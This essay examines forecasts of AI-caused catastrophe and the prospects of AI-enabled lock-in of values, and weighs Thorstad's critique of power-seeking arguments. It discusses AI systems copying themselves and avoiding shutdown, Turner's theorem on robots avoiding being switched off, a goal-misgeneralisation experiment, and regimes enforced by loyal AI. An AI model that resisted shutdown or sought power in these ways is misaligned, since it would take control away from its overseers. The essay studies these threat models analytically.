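| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

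In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. Comparing the 10 percent with the 3 percent from 2022 doesn't show that experts now think extinction is three times as likely. A catastrophe that killed 800 million people would leave more than seven billion to rebuild. Whether they succeeded would matter greatly to a longtermist, but the question doesn't cover it.

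### What a deadline of 2100 leaves out

Ending AI forecasts at 2100 is useful even if later years matter just as much. The forecasts then cover the period that people alive today can most easily influence, and forecasters know a little about the technology and governments involved. People in 2100 will be better placed to forecast the risks of the following century. For similar reasons, surgeons often report how many patients die within 30 days of an operation, although later deaths matter too. Most deaths caused by the operation happen within that time, and using the same period lets hospitals compare their results.

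The deadline is misleading when someone treats it as the end of the risk. A policy that only postponed a disaster from 2099 to 2101 would look like a complete success, and a slow decline that ended in collapse in 2110 wouldn't appear in the figures.

A deadline can also exaggerate disagreement. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, for eight weeks of reading and argument. At the end, the worried group's median chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20 percent and the sceptics' was 0.12 percent. But the worried group gave a 40 percent chance of severe harm from AI over the next thousand years, and the sceptics gave 30 percent.

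The longer-range question covered more kinds of harm, including a halving of the population and very low human well-being, so the extra 900 years don't explain all of the convergence. But timing was clearly a large part of the dispute. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people at nearly all economically important mental tasks by 2100. The worried group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics seem almost unconcerned in forecasts that stop at 2100, but over a thousand years they are nearly as pessimistic as the worried group.

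In the same study, a question about this century also required a far longer forecast. The study's definition of existential catastrophe included a collapse, beginning before 2100, that kept the world's population below a million, or its annual economic output below $1 trillion, for at least a million years. A forecaster who thought a collapse that severe was likely, but expected the survivors to recover within 50,000 years, should not have counted it. Participants therefore also had to judge how long a collapse would last, and a single percentage doesn't show how they did so.

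### Which forecasts anyone can check

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and experts did about equally well overall on 38 questions from the 2022 tournament that had resolved by mid-2025. This gives us little help in choosing between 0.38 and 3 percent as the probability of extinction.

Most of the questions from the 2023 study will resolve by 2030. Participants looked for questions whose answers would most reduce the disagreement between the two groups. One of the best was whether independent testers would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The researchers expected the answer to reduce the gap between a typical pair of opponents, on average, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

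Many people alive today will also see how the forecasts for 2050 turn out, and a child born in 2026 could check those for 2100 at age 74. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its 2026 panel how likely it was that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median expert gave it a 62 percent chance, the median superforecaster 70 percent, and the median member of the public 35 percent.

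Reaching 2100 safely would be only weak evidence about which group in the 2023 study was right, and extinction would leave nobody to score the forecasts. The sceptics gave a safe outcome a probability of 99.88 percent and the worried group gave it 80 percent. Someone who began by thinking the two groups equally likely to be right should therefore be only about 56 percent confident in the sceptics if humanity reaches 2100 safely.

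People often disagree about forecasts that no one alive today can check, such as a forecast that an effect will last for a million years. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used AI models to break down arguments from the Lex Fridman podcast into their premises. They found that guests who disagreed about existential risk differed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about cause and effect. The AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both consider human extinction unacceptable but disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from its failures. Podcast guests aren't a representative sample, but their arguments cover recovery, which most surveys leave out.

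### How values might be made to last

In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in detail that AI could preserve a set of values almost indefinitely. Forethought researches the transition to advanced AI. The paper defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular person. It calls a feature of the world locked in once its long-run outcome is far less uncertain than before.

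*AGI and Lock-in* argues that AGI would allow people to build institutions that pursued almost any values for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions. It discusses only briefly whether anyone would want to build them. William MacAskill takes up that question in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) and argues that events in our lifetimes are fairly likely to have effects that last for a meaningful part of civilisation's future.

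MacAskill imagines a dominant world power that wants to make its constitution permanent. It trains an AI to understand and enforce the constitution, puts loyal AI systems in charge of the police and army, and stores copies of the original AI in many places. As the working systems learn new things, a stored copy checks that they still follow the constitution. He compares this to the US Supreme Court summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what they meant.

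For this to work, developers must be able to give an AI exactly the values they intend, which they can't yet do reliably. Those values must also stay the same while the AI learns. Finnveden and colleagues are less certain that they would than they are about the rest of their argument. People's values seem to be mixed up with their habits and intuitions, and if the same is true of AI, new experiences could change its goals.

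Their solution is to start a fresh copy of the original AI for each difficult decision. After 10,000 years, however, the copy would have to learn about a world its makers had never imagined before it could judge anything, and the way someone described that world could influence its verdict. They suggest giving many copies different descriptions and letting the copies discuss the case. An institution that was still worried could halt progress in philosophy and technology altogether, but if it did so too early, it might not be able to leave Earth before the planet became uninhabitable.

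Preserving the data is much easier. If each of three copies has an independent 1 percent chance of an error in a given place, the majority will be wrong there about three times in 10,000. With eleven copies, this falls to about once in two billion. These rates hold only if someone keeps replacing worn-out hardware and the errors are independent. If the designers gave all eleven copies the same flaw, they would all contain the same error, and comparing them would not reveal it.

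A worldwide disaster could also destroy every copy. At Ord's rate of one in 10,000 per century for natural existential risks, the chance of going a million years without such a catastrophe is only 37 percent. Finnveden and colleagues reply that machines with their own power supply could survive most of these disasters, since asteroids and volcanoes threaten life worldwide mainly by blocking out sunlight. Their argument is reasonable for machines that can also mine, manufacture and repair everything they need.

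Governments have always depended on people, who die, change their minds or refuse to shoot their neighbours. AI police and soldiers would not age, and a regime that used them could rule without its subjects' cooperation. MacAskill adds that rulers might extend their own lives, or design later generations to approve of them. But longer lives might matter less than he thinks. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg which found that without ageing, the average dictator would have stayed in power only four years longer.

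The regime would also need to keep its AI at least as capable as anyone else's, because loyal systems might not understand what a much more capable rival was doing. It might therefore have to ban more capable AI everywhere, including in its own laboratories. Finnveden and colleagues are most uncertain about cybersecurity. If every police robot ran the same software, a single hack could quickly disarm the state. The regime could also end peacefully, because a dictator might choose to give up power, as MacAskill accepts.

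Even a regime that controls its own people may have foreign enemies. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years before other countries destroyed it. A world government would have no such enemies, provided it could stop dissidents from leaving for space and building a rival power there. Several states might also last side by side if defence remained much easier than attack. MacAskill thinks this could be true between star systems, so that whoever settled them first could keep them indefinitely. But defence would have to keep its advantage against every weapon anyone ever invented, and castles and trenches protected defenders only until attackers found ways around them. Alien civilisations could also arrive eventually, though probably not for hundreds of millions of years.

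### Getting there by stages

A regime doesn't need all this in place from the start. MacAskill describes leaders who can make themselves safe for ten years, use that time to secure the next 20, and then use those 20 to secure another 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

Seventeen such periods would take the regime past a million years. If it had a 95 percent chance of surviving each one, it would have a 42 percent chance of surviving them all. At 80 percent each, the chance of surviving them all would be only about 2 percent. The argument therefore depends on the regime's yearly risk of ending falling as fast as the periods lengthen. The seventeenth period alone lasts about 655,000 years, and a 95 percent chance of surviving it requires a risk of about one in 13 million a year, far lower than that of any government we know of.

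The timing depends on AGI as well. MacAskill cites an estimate from the forecasting site Metaculus of a 77 percent chance that AGI, by one definition, arrives by 2045. The 2026 panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* was more cautious. Its median expert chose 2050, assuming that AGI arrives before 2100. The panel used a demanding definition, so the two forecasts may be closer than they look.

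### Would AI seek power?

Some of the decisive events people fear involve AI seizing power for itself. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) criticises a leading argument for expecting this. The argument is that power helps with almost any goal, so AI systems with many different goals will seek it, and some will permanently take it from humanity.

Thorstad replies that an agent won't necessarily pursue something just because it would be useful. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. To predict catastrophe, we need to show that many AI systems would want power so much and care so little about the consequences that they would permanently disempower humanity to get it.

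His opponents answer that training could easily produce AI without the scruples that stop people from robbing banks. In one experiment, an agent trained to open chests with keys learned to pursue the keys themselves. When keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad accepts that such mistakes happen but thinks they fall far short of what the argument requires, because an AI that valued green tea slightly too highly would have the wrong goals but pose no danger to humanity.

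He also thinks that modern systems understand instructions too well to make the absurd mistakes in older thought experiments. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the search for a cancer cure, and it refused on moral grounds. This is fairly weak evidence, because it shows that the model could recognise a terrible plan when somebody described it, but not how an AI would behave while pursuing a goal by itself for months.

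In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to formulate the argument from power mathematically. In a simplified example, a robot can either switch itself off for good or enter a room with three places where it can stay. If we assign four different values to these four outcomes at random, the highest value will go to one of the places in the room three times out of four. Most possible sets of values therefore give the robot a reason to avoid being switched off, and Turner and colleagues conjecture that such agents would also tend to gather resources at other agents' expense.

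Thorstad objects that training doesn't assign values at random. When he meets an old lady at a crossing, he could help her across, rob her, blackmail her or murder her. Three of these four options are crimes, but that doesn't make him likely to commit one.

He also imagines replacing the off switch with "Dreamland", a huge collection of harmless states, such as counting sheep, which the robot can never leave once it enters. By the same reasoning, most robots would choose to enter Dreamland. If this would work, designers have an easy way to make AI safe. But if a clever robot would realise that these states are all much the same, the number of states is not a good guide to what it would do.

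Dreamland is a good objection to treating the theorem as a forecast, but it doesn't show that disaster is unlikely. Thorstad claims only that the leading arguments fail to establish their conclusion. Training could still produce dangerous goals for reasons unrelated to counting possibilities. His criticism should make a forecaster less confident in a high estimate if she relied on these arguments, but it shouldn't affect her much if she relied on how AI systems had behaved in tests.

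It also has little bearing on lock-in by people. A dictator who wants to rule forever needs AI that obeys him, not AI that seeks power for itself. Better methods of controlling an AI's goals could make an AI takeover less likely but a permanent human tyranny easier to build.

### Nothing to compare it with

Even people who believe in lock-in admit there is little evidence for it. Holden Karnofsky has argued that this could be the most important century in history, partly because AI might make societies stable for billions of years. In the Cold Takes post *Weak point in “most important century”*, he names lock-in as one of the weakest parts of his argument and calls his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy". The later report by Finnveden and colleagues is far more thorough, but it also concerns machines and institutions that nobody has built.

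In *On the Prospects of Longtermism*, Persson and Savulescu (2024) accept that values could become locked in, but they doubt that concern for the far future will be one of those values while people remain partial to themselves and those close to them. They also argue that accidental effects are more likely to be bad, because harming people is easier than helping them. If they are right, longtermists have more reason to prevent lock-in than to try to choose which values get locked in.

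People have often attempted lock-in, but never succeeded on anything like this scale. MacAskill mentions that Mary I had English Protestants burned at the stake, and that Elizabeth I was executing Catholics only a few years later. He uses such cases to show that rulers often try to entrench their beliefs. They do try, but Mary's death was enough to reverse her policy. His most hopeful example is the US Constitution, which has preserved some of its authors' values in a recognisable form for more than two centuries, or about 0.025% of a million years.

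Rulers have had more success at destroying beliefs. The Albigensian Crusade of 1209 to 1229 killed about 200,000 Cathars, members of a dissenting Christian sect in southern France, and the sect had disappeared from Europe by 1350. It has had no continuous following since, even without further suppression. The Church that destroyed it had to keep working to maintain its own authority, and lost much of Europe to Protestantism two centuries later.

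MacAskill replies that past upheaval doesn't mean the future will be equally unsettled, just as a roulette ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins but always ends up in a slot. He is right that history can't rule out lock-in, especially if AI removes the things that brought down earlier regimes. But we know that roulette balls settle because we have seen it happen thousands of times, and we have no such evidence for civilisations.

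Finnveden and colleagues argue more generally that if society has a fixed chance each year of entering a state it will never leave, it will almost certainly enter one eventually. This holds only if the chance is above zero, and it might be zero. They also note that societies that keep thinking carefully about ethics might all end up with similar values, which would make early choices matter less.

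### Extinction needs no guards

Extinction is permanent without anyone having to maintain it, whereas a permanent tyranny would have to defeat every rebellion, correct every fault in its machines and keep out every rival.

MacAskill points out that someone else might take our place. If people died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks there is a more than 50 percent chance that another species would eventually develop intelligence and technology. If none did, he puts the chance of aliens settling our part of the universe at about 50 percent. That leaves about a 25 percent chance that the region stays empty. If the newcomers would do as well as us, preventing extinction is worth roughly 75 percent less than if no one would replace us.

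The first of these estimates is very uncertain. Only one species on Earth has developed advanced technology in about four billion years of life, and if intelligence is one of the hard steps in Hanson and colleagues' model, it may not evolve here again. The newcomers would probably take many millions of years to appear, so a person with a valuation horizon of a million years can almost ignore both possibilities.

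A hostile AI might kill everyone and take our place, so judging the loss would again mean comparing its future with the one people would have had. MacAskill argues that anyone willing to do this has no strong reason to refuse to compare a future led by the United States with one led by China. Some people will reply that all human futures are more like one another than like an AI's, but he thinks human futures could still differ enormously in value.

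A forecaster who is sure that extinction is permanent still doesn't know how much value would be lost. She needs to estimate how long humanity would otherwise have lasted, how good people's lives would have been, and who might replace humanity. These are the uncertainties in Thorstad's risk calculations and Tarsney's model. They may be just as large as the uncertainty about a tyrant's robots, but she doesn't also have to predict that somebody will keep humanity extinct.

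Suppose this forecaster trusts no prediction about politics or technology after 2100. She does better to forecast separately how long each outcome would last than to apply one cutoff to all of them or none at all. Ignoring everything after 2100 would leave out something she does know, which is that nobody will reverse extinction. But without a cutoff, she may treat a constitution enforced by AI as equally permanent, even though it would have to survive thousands of years of events she can't foresee.

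For lock-in, she could begin with questions about the next few decades, whose answers people will be able to check. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gives a roughly 25 percent chance that, if AI progress is rapid, two of today's eight largest democracies will become authoritarian by 2040. She could then ask whether those governments would still be authoritarian in 2060, and whether they would last longer if they relied on AI to keep order. The answers would give her some evidence about whether the first few periods in MacAskill's series are as easy to survive as he thinks, though they wouldn't show what will happen in a million years.
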